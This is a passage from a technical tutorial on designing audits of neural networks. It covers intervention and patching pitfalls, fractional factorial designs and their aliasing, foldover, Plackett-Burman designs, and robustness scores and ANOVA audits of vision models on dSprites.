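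*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a stricter standard, under which an irrelevant component can take any value it took during pretraining without changing the result. This standard was much harder for the paper's circuits to meet than replacing components with their averages. The paper defends using averages by arguing that unnatural states should harm performance much more often than they help. This argument is plausible when the replacement value is fixed, but not when the intervention uses a direction trained to produce the right answer.

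For patching, the choice of the other prompt matters as much. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares replacing a name with another name to adding random noise to it. On clean sentences like the one about Mary and John, the heads that copy the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. A swap preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise split the attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring the heads that steer the copying recovered the whole logit difference after a swap and about half of it after noise. A swap is therefore the better default. A similar prompt is also better than a distant one because, as Liu and Chen note, interactions grow with the distance between the two runs.

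The result also depends on which word the auditor swaps. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three copying heads, while changing the two earlier names found all three with almost every technique. Both results are valid because the two swaps remove different information. The auditor should define the factor by both the component and the contrast, for example "this head's output, from a prompt in which the other name repeats". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions. An audit can do this for a small part of its design and report which effects hold across the interventions.

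### Why many factors make it worse

Balanced designs need fewer runs, but they move the network further from its normal states. With twenty components, a one-at-a-time plan alters one component per run, while a balanced design alters about ten. If each alteration shifts the activations by half a standard deviation in the same direction, ten alterations shift them by five standard deviations. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift is only about 1.6 standard deviations.

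Even a short distance can be a problem, because values that are each natural may never occur together. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing values from natural states always gives another natural state only if the natural states already include every combination of those values. Activations in a trained network are correlated, so they rarely meet this condition.

In one of their examples, a layer outputs h1 − h2 + (h3 + h4)/2, where h1 and h2 cancel because they are equal on every natural input. We can treat h1 and h2 as two factors with levels 1 and 3, and hold the other values at 1.

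| h1 | h2 | Output | h1 and h2 equal, as on natural inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

A full factorial experiment without noise gives main effects of +2 and −2 and no interaction. The pair does nothing on natural inputs, so both effects come entirely from the two configurations that cannot occur naturally. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but partial cancellation would distort the effects in the same direction.

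With more factors, a configuration is also more likely to contain an impossible combination. If twenty factors form ten pairs, and each pair has one impossible combination out of four, only 0.75¹⁰ of all configurations, or 5.6 percent, are possible. A plan that varies the same factors one at a time might contain no impossible configurations.

### Checks before the first run

The auditor should first confirm that each intervention on its own makes the intended change, not just some change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) counts all changes in an agent's chosen action separately from changes to the action the researchers intended. A readout from the agent's activations predicted how settled its choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but none of the interventions tested could reliably write to those activations. An audit using these interventions could have reported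 that a factor had no effect when the factor had never been set.

If the intervention uses a learned direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also patching the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. In one film review, intervening with a learned direction at the word "cherished" moved the answer 8.5 times as far as patching the whole state there. Tanyel and Ayvaz would not count the extra movement as evidence about that place.

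Next, the auditor should list the properties that ought to stay fixed and measure them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) took questions about one concept that the model had answered correctly, and applied edits that turn a second concept into a third. Its own method scored 0.56 on the intended change and made 21 percent of those answers wrong. The method with the fewest side effects made only 6 percent wrong but scored 0.16, so the two methods had equal side effects per unit of intended change. Input edits need the same check, since an image generator may alter the lighting when asked to change a colour.

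Comparing a direction with random directions of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), adding a direction that separates two kinds of graph recovered 0.449 of the difference between them, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. However, a random direction is too weak a control for DAS, which trains its direction to change the output. The control for DAS should be a direction trained in the same way on shuffled labels.

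After these checks on single interventions, the auditor should measure the distance from natural activations at every planned configuration, because changes that are small on their own can add up to a large one. A few prompts per configuration are enough for a first pass. One reasonable rule is to flag any configuration further out than 99 percent of natural activations, using activations that were not used to set the distance scale. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a useful control. In Gemma 3, interventions at two adjacent token positions moved the activations about equally far from normal, but those at the first position changed the model's stated confidence far more, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

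An intervention can produce activations close to natural ones and still succeed through the wrong mechanism. On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, successes through planted pathways lay closer to the natural activations than genuine successes did, and two common distance measures detected them with AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen instead hold later neurons within the ranges they take on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the response disappears. This test detected wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left their ranges. When only the combination of values was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A design with many patches can easily create such combinations, and no available test detects them reliably.

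### Dropping configurations and keeping the balance

The design should exclude input configurations that cannot exist, such as an image that contains no mug and a red mug. It should not exclude a configuration just because it is rare in the training data, such as a red mug in the street, since the audit exists partly to test combinations that the training data lacked. An internal state is impossible if no input could produce it, but the auditor can seldom be certain of this. It is therefore better to flag suspect states than to drop them, particularly for joint removals, which are always somewhat unnatural but are needed to find backups. The auditor should set the flags before looking at any responses and report the effects with and without the flagged runs.

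Dropping configurations upsets the balance that makes factorial estimates simple. Repainting the mug in the kitchen lowers its score by 0.02. But if the red mug in the street were impossible, the remaining red mug would score 0.88 and the two white ones would average 0.88, so colour would seem to have no effect. The white average includes the street and the red score does not, so the estimate for colour includes part of the background's effect. A regression on both factors recovers the −0.02, but only by assuming that the factors do not interact.

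Dropping runs can also reduce precision by more than expected from the number dropped. Suppose a complete eight-run design for three factors A, B and C loses the two runs in which A and B are both at +1. The columns for A and B then have a correlation of −0.5, and the variance of A's estimated effect doubles from σ²/2 to σ², although only a quarter of the runs are gone. The interaction of A and B can no longer be estimated.

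Redefining the factors before choosing the runs is often better. The auditor can treat two activations that always move together as one factor and patch both. If A and B merely exclude each other, the auditor can merge them into one factor with three levels: neither, A only and B only. Every level then combines with both levels of C, and the six runs are balanced again.

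## Fractional factorial designs: saving runs and reading aliases

A fractional factorial design is a balanced subset of the 2^k configurations of k two-level factors. Running only a subset causes aliasing, which means that when effects have matching columns in the chosen runs, the data give only their sum. An auditor can work out which effects will be summed before making any runs. Finney described aliasing in 1945. Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, credits the later popularity of fractional designs to Box and Hunter's *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (1961), which replaced the abstract algebra with a recipe for multiplying signs.

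### An audit with a known answer

Suppose an auditor renders pictures of a table and records a vision model's raw score for "mug". There are six factors.

| Factor | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (target concept) | no mug | mug |
| B | dim light | bright light |
| C | kitchen | street |
| D | nobody in view | person in view |
| E | level camera | overhead camera |
| F | sharp | blurred |

The auditor does not know it, but the model follows this rule:

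score = 2A + 0.5B − AC, minus 4 when D = E = F = +1

A sound representation would respond only to A, so this one has three faults. Bright light raises the score a little. The mug adds 6 points in the kitchen but only 2 in the street. The score drops by 4 points when a blurred overhead picture includes a person, with or without the mug. In the expansion, this last fault contributes −0.5 to each of eight coefficients: the constant, D, E, F, DE, DF, EF and DEF.

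An auditor with six factors can and should run all 64 configurations. The example is small so that a reader can check it by hand.

Changing one factor at a time from the all −1 baseline takes seven runs and gives changes of 6, 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0 for A to F. The true main effects are 4, 1, 0, −1, −1 and −1. This plan overstates the mug's effect because the baseline is a kitchen. It also attributes an effect to the street background, which has none on average, and does not detect the triple fault.

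### Eight runs from three generators

To build an eight-run design, the auditor lists all eight combinations of A, B and C, then sets each remaining factor by a rule called a generator. Here the generators are D = AB, E = AC and F = BC, so a person is in view whenever A and B have the same sign. Lecture notes from Purdue University use the same design but label the factors with numbers instead of letters.

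| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | −7.5 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | 2.5 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | −2.5 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | 3.5 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | −1.5 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | 0.5 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | −0.5 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | −2.5 |

The auditor calculates the coefficients as in a full experiment. For E, this gives (−12 − 4)/8 = −2. The full list is A 2, B 0.5, C 0, D −1, E −2 and F −1. The first three are exactly right. An auditor who trusted the whole list would report that an overhead camera lowers the mug score as much as a mug raises it, but the camera's true coefficient is −0.5.

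The generators explain the error. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I, so multiplying both sides of D = AB by D gives I = ABD. The other two generators give I = ACE and I = BCF. Products of these "words" must also equal I, which yields the complete defining relation:

I = ABD = ACE = BCF = BCDE = ACDF = ABEF = DEF

To find what shares a column with E, the auditor multiplies every word by E and cancels squared letters. This gives seven aliases, including AC from ACE and DF from DEF. Pashley and Bind (2021) show in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* that the expected estimate is the sum of the effect and all its aliases, each with its sign. The table lists the aliases with one or two factors. The longer ones are all zero here except DEF, which is aliased with the mean.

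| Column | What it estimates | True coefficients | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A + BD + CE | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| B | B + AD + CF | 0.5 + 0 + 0 | 0.5 |
| C | C + AE + BF | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| D | D + AB + EF | −0.5 + 0 − 0.5 | −1 |
| E | E + AC + DF | −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 | −2 |
| F | F + BC + DE | −0.5 + 0 − 0.5 | −1 |
| ABC | AF + BE + CD | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

So half of E's apparent effect comes from the mug's weaker effect in the street. Running more prompts per configuration would estimate the same sum more precisely, but would not separate its two parts.

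The sign of a generator matters too. With D = −AB, the word DEF equals −1 in every run, so D, E and F are never all +1 together, even though the design is equally good by every textbook criterion. The estimates become A = 2, B = 0.5, C = 0, D = 0, E = −1 and F = 0, which don't reveal the triple fault. The design has eight versions, one for each choice of signs, and four of them never include the faulty combination. Drawing the signs at random for each audit at least prevents every audit from missing the same combinations.

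Losing a run also changes the aliases, which matters when the auditor has excluded an impossible configuration. Pashley and Bind give an example with three factors in which the combination A = +1, B = +1, C = −1 is missing from the eight. Comparing the three remaining A = +1 runs with their A = −1 partners estimates A plus a third of (BC + ABC − AC). Using only the four runs in which B and C agree estimates A + ABC instead. The second approach is better if three-factor interactions are negligible, although it discards three of the seven runs.

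### Resolution, and what sixteen runs add

The length of the shortest word in the defining relation is the design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral. Box and Hunter's general rule is that in a design of resolution R, an effect of p factors never shares a column with an effect of fewer than R − p factors. In practice this means:

| Resolution | Main effects share columns with | Pairs share columns with | Smallest regular design for 6 factors | For 20 factors |
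|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | pairs | main effects, other pairs | 8 runs | 32 runs |
| IV | triples at worst | other pairs | 16 runs | 64 runs |
| V or more | products of four or more | triples at worst | 32 runs | 512 runs |

A larger regular design (one built from generators) does not automatically have a higher resolution. Wu's worked example has sixteen runs for six factors, but it is only resolution III because one generator sets the fifth factor equal to the product of the first two (E = AB). Setting E = ABC and F = BCD instead gives the words ABCE, BCDF and ADEF, which makes the design resolution IV with the same sixteen runs.

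In the mug audit this second design gives:

| Column | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A (with DEF) | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 |
| C | 0 |
| D, E and F | −0.5 each |
| AC with BE | −1 |
| AD with EF | −0.5 |
| AF with DE | −0.5 |
| AE with BC and DF | −0.5 |
| All other pairs | 0 |

The camera's coefficient is now right, and the auditor can tell from the estimates that some pair of factors interacts strongly. But the coefficient for A, the mug, has dropped from 2 to 1.5, because ADEF = +1 means that the mug is present whenever D, E and F are all +1. The auditor never sees the triple fault in a picture without a mug, so the mug's estimate includes part of the drop that the fault causes.

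The −1 could belong to AC or BE. A common rule of thumb is that factors interact only if they also have main effects. B and E both have main effects (0.5 and −0.5) and C has none, so an analyst following the rule would wrongly attribute the −1 to BE.

Four more runs settle the question. The auditor crosses A with C and holds the other factors at −1, so that BE cannot vary.

| | No mug | Mug |
|---|---|---|
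| Kitchen | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| Street | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The interaction coefficient is (−3.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 + 1.5)/4 = −1, so it belongs to AC. One of these four runs, the one with every factor at −1, is already among the sixteen, so a model without noise needs only three new runs.

The same four runs also help distinguish the triple fault from another explanation that fits the sixteen scores exactly as well. In that explanation, a person, an overhead camera and blur each separately lower the score by 2, but only when there is a mug. Many analysts would prefer it because it needs no interaction beyond pairs. It predicts a mug coefficient of 3 in the four new runs, while the triple fault predicts 2. The result is 2. One further run, with no mug and D = E = F = +1, tests the triple fault directly. With B and C at −1, it scores −7.5, while the rival explanation predicts −3.5.

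Wu argues that an auditor can sometimes separate aliased effects without new runs by describing the data with conditional main effects, such as the effect of A when D is +1. In a filtration experiment with four factors and eight runs, the usual analysis found five significant effects, and the conditional version explained the data about as well with three. This relies on preferring the shorter explanation, since the method adds no information. It works best when a factor matters at only one setting of another, which makes the main effect and the interaction equal in size. In the mug audit, neither candidate for the −1 has that pattern, so the extra runs are the safer choice.

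With 32 runs and the single defining word ABCDEF, the design correctly estimates every main effect and pairwise interaction in the mug audit, and DEF is aliased only with ABC. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes the ENACT experiment, a half-fraction of the same size. ENACT randomised 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to the feedback from clinical audits. The planned analysis included every main effect, every pairwise interaction and half of the three-way interactions, since each three-way interaction was aliased with another.

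An audit report should print the generators with their signs so that a reader can work out the aliases, because the resolution alone does not identify the design. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) tested ten settings of simulated auctions among learning algorithms with a half-fraction and 1,024 observations, and called the design resolution V. But a half-fraction has only one defining word, and if that word contains all ten factors, the resolution is X for the same number of runs.

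### How a faulty model can pass

Aliased effects with the same sign inflate each other, as they did for E, while those with opposite signs can cancel. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) calls these biases amalgamation and cancellation. Cancellation is worse for an audit because the results give the auditor no reason to check further.

A second model has score = 2A + E − AC. In the eight-run design E always equals AC, so the last two terms cancel in every run. All eight scores are exactly +2 with a mug and −2 without one, and the estimates make the model look like a perfect mug detector. But in a street scene with a mug and a level camera, the score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. In a street scene with no mug and an overhead camera, it is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. The audit missed that the model gives these two pictures the same score because it included neither of them.

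The coefficients would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but their sum only has to fall below the tolerance for the model to pass, and each estimate in this design is a sum of eight coefficients. Running a second fraction in which the signs differ guards against this. With E = −AC, the estimate for E in this model is 2 instead of 0.

### Foldover

A second fraction is also the usual remedy when an estimate looks suspicious. In a foldover, the auditor repeats the design with every sign reversed. This flips each factor's column but leaves the product of any two factors unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel. In the first eight runs of the original mug audit, E's column measured E + AC + DF and gave −2. In the reversed runs, it measures E − AC − DF and gives 1. Half the sum of these two estimates is −0.5, which is E's true coefficient, and half their difference is −1.5, which is AC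 + DF.

Box and Hunter separate effects in the same way, with two fractions of a four-factor design. Their first eight runs give −1.6 for the sum of the interactions 12 and 34, and the second eight give 0.8 for the difference, 12 minus 34. The 12 interaction is therefore −0.4 and the 34 interaction −1.2. An analyst who stopped after the first fraction and attributed the whole −1.6 to 12 would have picked the weaker interaction.

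*Foldover Plans for Factorial Designs* (2003) notes that repeating a resolution III design with every sign reversed produces a combined design of resolution IV. In the mug audit, the sixteen combined runs give main coefficients of 2, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, all of which are now correct. The other sixteen-run design, also resolution IV, gave 1.5 for A. The folded design did better by luck, because DEF does not share a column with any main effect in it. BEF does share one with A, so a fault involving light, camera and blur would have distorted the mug's coefficient.

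If only E is in doubt, the auditor can instead reverse E's column alone. This separates E from every pair, and separates every pair containing E from the main effects and the other pairs. The remaining main effects stay aliased with pairs.

Foldover also often leaves spare columns that no main effect or pair can influence. If there are no larger interactions, these columns contain only noise, so they provide an estimate of the noise that does not depend on which effects the analyst later includes. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case. The folded mug design has two spare columns. When an audit has little noise, an auditor can instead use them to check for triples. Here one column gives 0 and the other −0.5, which comes from DEF.

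Folding greatly improves even a one-at-a-time plan. Woods and Lewis describe a folded design that starts with all factors at −1 and raises each in turn, then starts with all at +1 and lowers each in turn. This takes 2k + 2 runs for k factors, or fourteen in the mug audit.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from −1 to +1, others at −1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from −1 to +1, others at +1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
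| Quarter of the sum | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Quarter of the difference | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The third row combines each main effect with interactions among odd numbers of factors, starting at three. The fourth combines interactions among even numbers of factors, and it correctly marks every factor except B as having an effect that depends on others. The fourteen runs also include every combination of settings for any three factors, so the combination behind any three-factor fault is run at least once (a later section discusses covering arrays, which are built for this property). Like the ordinary one-at-a-time plan, the folded plan gives imprecise estimates, because each uses only four of the runs. Each number is also a sum of many interactions, which can cancel one another.

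### Plackett-Burman designs and partial aliasing

The number of runs in a regular design must be a power of two, such as 4, 8, 16 or 32. In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that allow any multiple of four runs, so twelve runs can handle eleven factors, while a regular resolution III design would need sixteen.

The twelve-run Plackett-Burman design saves runs but has more complicated aliases than a regular design. In a regular design, any two columns are either identical up to sign or uncorrelated. In the Plackett-Burman design, each two-factor interaction's column has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3 with the column of every factor outside the pair. Woods and Lewis compare this design with the regular sixteen-run design for eleven factors. An interaction biases at most one main effect by its full size in the sixteen-run design, but biases nine by a third of its size each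 in the twelve-run design.

Small biases can still add up to a serious mistake. Assigning A to F to the first six columns of the twelve-run table in Woods and Lewis gives these estimates for the mug audit:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficient | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Twelve-run estimate | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates for the three factors behind the largest fault are all exactly zero. For D, contributions of +1/3 from AC and +1/6 from EF cancel the true effect of −1/2. The example was not tuned to produce this result. The faulty combination occurs in one of the twelve runs, where the score is 4 points too low, so an auditor who also read the individual scores might notice the fault.

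Partial aliasing can also sometimes help an analyst work out which interactions are present, because no pair's column is identical to a factor's. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2008) reviews a procedure that Hamada and Wu proposed in 1992. The analyst selects the significant main effects, adds interactions that involve at least one of them, then reconsiders all the main effects, and repeats until the model stops changing.

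The standard example is an experiment on how long repaired metal castings last, with seven factors and twelve runs. The original analysis chose a model with factors F and D, which explained 59 percent of the variation. D's coefficient was −0.258, the opposite sign to what earlier work had led the experimenters to expect. Hamada and Wu replaced D with the interaction FG, whose coefficient was −0.459, and the new model explained 89 percent. The original estimate for D was really an estimate of D + FG/3, so the interaction accounts for about −0.15 of it. The remaining −0.1 is small enough to be noise, so the data are consistent with the earlier work but do not confirm it.

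Any three columns of the twelve-run design also contain all eight combinations of three factors, so if only three factors matter, the auditor can estimate all their main effects and interactions. The regular eight-run design lacks this property because D, E and F appear in only four of their eight combinations. But all six factors matter in the mug audit. The auditor would find nothing for D, E or F in Hamada and Wu's first step, and the pairs among them could enter the model only if a later step brought one of the three back.

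### The assumptions behind the savings

Statisticians justify ignoring aliases when they read a fraction by citing three regularities in past experiments. Effect sparsity means that only a few effects are large. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. Effect heredity means that two factors interact only if both have main effects (the strong form) or if at least one does (the weak form).

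Woods and Lewis cite substantial evidence from physical experiments for hierarchy, but also evidence, particularly from industry, that strong heredity can fail. Such failures are a problem for the traditional routine of finding the main effects first and then looking for interactions only among the factors that have them. According to *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions*, this routine "requires a firm belief in strong effect heredity". In the mug audit, it would drop the background after the first stage and miss the interaction that weakens the mug's effect by two thirds.

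Box and Hunter's reason for expecting hierarchy may not apply to networks. They expected the response to vary smoothly with a continuous variable such as temperature, and they expected the two versions of a qualitative variable, such as two solvents, to behave similarly. Over a small range, a smooth response is close to a straight line, and interactions are corrections to it. An audit of a network often makes large, abrupt changes instead, such as replacing one word with another or removing an attention head, and there may be a threshold between the two levels.

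Some of the faults described earlier inherently violate effect hierarchy. Backup components and rare combinations produce interactions as large as the main effects, and in the two-concept bottleneck model the interaction was nine times as large. Using a better response scale removes only some interactions.

Rawat's auction experiments provide some evidence from learning software, though not from concept representations. The results fit the sparsity assumption well. The number of bidders mattered far more than the learning settings in the unconstrained experiments, and budgets mattered most when bidders had them. However, the effect of the auction's format depended on the kind of algorithm. First-price auctions earned less than second-price auctions with one family of learning algorithms and more with algorithms that spread a fixed budget over time. Averaging over such a reversal could leave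 almost no main effect, and a search guided by strong heredity would then ignore the format. These were separate experiments with different bidding environments, so they do not measure that interaction directly.

Networks are probably more like numerical simulations than chemical plants, since networks and simulations can both be deterministic. Woods and Lewis suspect that screening mistakes in simulations come mainly from fitting too simple a model, and they recommend methods with weaker assumptions when the response is likely to be highly nonlinear. Stallrich and colleagues found in simulations that their folded designs did at least as well as traditional ones when sparsity and hierarchy held, and significantly better when they did not. An auditor who doubts these assumptions therefore has reason to prefer a folded design to a resolution III fraction.

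Box and Hunter treated the assumption that interactions are negligible as tentative, to be checked as results came in. Auditors can check it more thoroughly than Box and Hunter could, because another run of a network usually costs far less than another batch of chemicals. A simple check is to predict the scores of a few configurations outside the fraction and then run them. These should include combinations with several unwanted factors at +1, since a prediction error there is the quickest sign that one of the aliased interactions is large.

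## Audits of image models with controllable factors

Image models suit designed audits because a renderer can set each factor of an image separately. Two published methods use rendered images to measure how strongly a model responds to factors that should not matter. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) scores a representation by its worst response. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) compares average errors. Both used dSprites, a set of 737,280 small images containing every combination of three shapes, six scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions.

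### A score for the worst nuisance setting

Suter and colleagues studied networks that compress an image into ten numbers, called features. Ideally each feature follows one factor and ignores the rest, and researchers then call the representation disentangled. To test a feature Z, the auditor picks the factor it should follow and treats the others as nuisance factors. The *post-interventional disagreement* is the distance between two means of Z. For the first, the auditor sets the concept to a value g and lets the nuisance factors vary. For the second, the auditor also sets the nuisance factors to particular values n:

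disagreement(g, n) = | mean of Z at g − mean of Z at g and n |

For each g, the auditor finds the n that gives the largest disagreement. The average of these maxima, weighted by how often each g occurs, goes into the interventional robustness score (IRS):

IRS = 1 − (average over g of the largest disagreement) / (largest distance of Z from its overall mean)

A score of 1 means that no nuisance setting moves the feature, and a score of 0 means that fixing the concept does not limit how far the feature can move.

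In the invented mug model from the previous section, the mean score with a mug present is 1.5 and the score furthest from it is −3.5, a distance of 5. Without a mug, the mean is −2.5 and the furthest score is −7.5, also a distance of 5. Over all 64 configurations, the mean is −0.5 and the furthest score is 7 away, so the IRS is 1 − 5/7 = 0.29. The triple fault occurs in only an eighth of the configurations, but it halves the IRS, which would otherwise be 0.57.

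Suter and colleagues can also estimate the score from existing data in which the factors are correlated, by giving less weight to combinations that occur too often. This requires that the factors do not cause one another and that the data contain the relevant combinations. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of images, but the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of factors. The auditor therefore still has too many configurations to run.

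### What the score found, and its blind spots

Earlier measures of disentanglement mostly consider one factor at a time. Some use mutual information, which measures how much information a feature carries about a factor. Others train a predictor for each factor and check which features it uses. Suter and colleagues compared both kinds with the IRS on 50 features from five trained models. One feature ranked in the top 33 percent by mutual information and the top 18 percent by predictor importance, but in the bottom 4 percent by IRS. On average, its value followed the object's scale almost linearly, but changing the object's position or orientation at a fixed scale could still change that value substantially. The older measures did not detect this because the feature's relationship with each of these other factors was noisy on its own, and part of the effect came from several factors together.

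Whole models also changed rank depending on the measure. β-TCVAE ranked first of five on the IRS (0.72) and last on predictor importance (0.16). This is weaker evidence, because its developers had not counted shape as a factor when they tuned it, and it used only a few of its ten features.

Later work also found that the measures disagree. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, trained 36 networks on each of three datasets and found that most measures had weak or even negative rank correlations with the IRS. The exception was their own measure, the share of a feature's information that concerns its factor. Researchers still use the IRS. For example, Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) report it for models of speech in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*.

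The interventional robustness score (IRS) is hard to interpret. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Disentanglement* that even a perfect representation scores below 1 if the auditor sorts a continuous factor into bins, because values within a bin still differ. The score also fell when they measured only some of the factors, although the representation had not changed. Yet a feature that mixes factors can score well above 0. If a feature is the average of two independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, fixing either one halves the largest deviation, so the IRS is 0.5.

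A high score also doesn't establish that the model has learned the concept. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian, 2022) reports good scores for models that had very little training and reconstructed their images badly. On the paper's own dataset of objects in realistic scenes, one model scored 0.88 on the IRS but 0.15 on a predictor-based measure, and the models tested had trouble reproducing the foreground objects at all.

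To summarise a feature, Suter and colleagues treat each factor in turn as its concept and keep the highest score. A feature that ignores the object and follows the background perfectly would therefore get the maximum score. An auditor interested in one concept should name it before scoring and report only the score for that concept.

### Analysis of variance on task loss

Sarkar's audit starts from a model's errors instead of its features. The auditor renders images with known factor levels, records the model's loss on each, and runs a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) for every factor. This groups the losses by the factor's level and computes

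F = (variation between the group means) / (variation within the groups)

with each part divided by its degrees of freedom. If the factor has no effect on the average loss, F is about 1. F also grows with the number of images, so a large F can come from a small effect measured many times.

Sarkar then sorts the factors into two kinds of gap. A Type I gap is a coverage failure, where the model does much worse on levels that were rare or missing in training. A Type II gap is a shortcut, where the loss depends significantly on a factor that should not matter. A factor that tests positive for both counts as Type I. The remedy for a Type I gap is to add varied new images at the missing levels. The remedy for a Type II gap is to train on pairs of images that differ only in that factor, and to penalize the model if it represents the two differently.

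In the first experiment, a network learned to name shapes from 30,000 dSprites images with two deliberate faults. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only five of the 40 orientations occurred. The audit used 5,000 balanced images. The table adds each factor's share of the variation in loss, calculated from F and the number of levels.

| Factor | F before | Share of variation | F after retraining |
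|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (the concept) | 219.7 | 8% | 8.3 |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 27% | 20.3 |
| Scale | 5.8 | 0.6% | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 0.9% | 1.5 |

Sarkar reports that the audit identified both planted faults, orientation as Type I and horizontal position as Type II. The evidence is strong for orientation but weak for horizontal position, because chance alone would give a share of about 0.6 percent. Scale and vertical position were also statistically significant, so they should count as gaps under Sarkar's rule, but the paper does not label them.

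The second experiment used a network that labels every pixel of a scene. Only one of the six factors, the objects' material, varied across its 500 training scenes. On 400 balanced audit scenes, background complexity had by far the largest F, 89.8, while occlusion had an F of 5.9. Sarkar labels background complexity a shortcut and occlusion a coverage gap. But every training scene had the same plain background, so the network could not have learned a correlation between the background and anything else. Its trouble with complex backgrounds looks like another coverage gap, so the experiment supports the ranking of the factors better than it supports the two labels.

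### Why the position shortcut nearly escaped

The planted position shortcut should have been easy to find, because position predicted shape perfectly in training. It barely registered because it is an interaction. Consider an extreme version of the model that ignores shape completely and answers "square" on the left, "ellipse" in the middle and "heart" on the right. Its errors on balanced images are:

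| | Left | Middle | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ellipse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Heart | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model's answer depends only on position, but its average error is the same at every position. A one-way analysis shows no effect of position or shape. The F of 2.1 in the real experiment must come from the network using the shortcut unevenly, and a more evenly used shortcut would have been harder to detect.

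Sarkar acknowledges that settings with many interactions may need a multi-way analysis. That analysis would have needed no new images here, because dividing the positions into the three planted zones gives nine combinations of shape and zone, with roughly 550 of the 5,000 audit images in each.

The IRS works well on this model if the auditor specifies which concept to test. The model's score for "square" is 1 for any shape on the left and 0 elsewhere. Fixing the shape does not narrow the score's range, so the IRS for shape is 0. The IRS for position is 1, so an auditor who kept only the higher value would record the feature as perfectly robust.

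### The eight-run plan

Sarkar attributes the method's efficiency to fractional designs, and gives the example of a resolution IV design with five factors in eight runs. At resolution IV, no main effect shares a column with a two-factor interaction. Eight runs cannot achieve this for five factors, because they provide only seven distinct columns of signs besides the constant one. The k main effects and the k − 1 two-factor interactions that include factor A must all have different columns, so 2k − 1 can be at most 7 and k at most 4. The textbook *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists eight-run designs as resolution IV for four factors and III for five, six or seven. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, works through a four-factor resolution IV example from chemistry.

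Sarkar's generators are D = AB and E = AC, which make ABD a defining word of length three. If the letters follow the order in which the paper lists the factors, A is shape, B is scale and D is horizontal position. The interaction of shape and horizontal position then has the same column as scale, so the planted shortcut would have appeared in the eight-run audit as an effect of scale.

The mistake did not affect the published results, because Sarkar didn't use the eight-run plan for them. The audits used the balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images, which an appendix justifies by their greater statistical power. That choice is sensible when images are easy to produce, but as a result the experiments don't measure how many runs a fraction saves. They also don't compare a fraction with a random sample of the same size.

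### After the correction

Retraining on images chosen by the audit improved both models, but images drawn at random from all factor combinations did at least as well. Adding the penalty on paired images to the audit-based retraining made the results slightly worse. In the table, "domain randomization" means varying the nuisance factors as widely as possible.

| Added training data | Shape accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
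|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0.948 |
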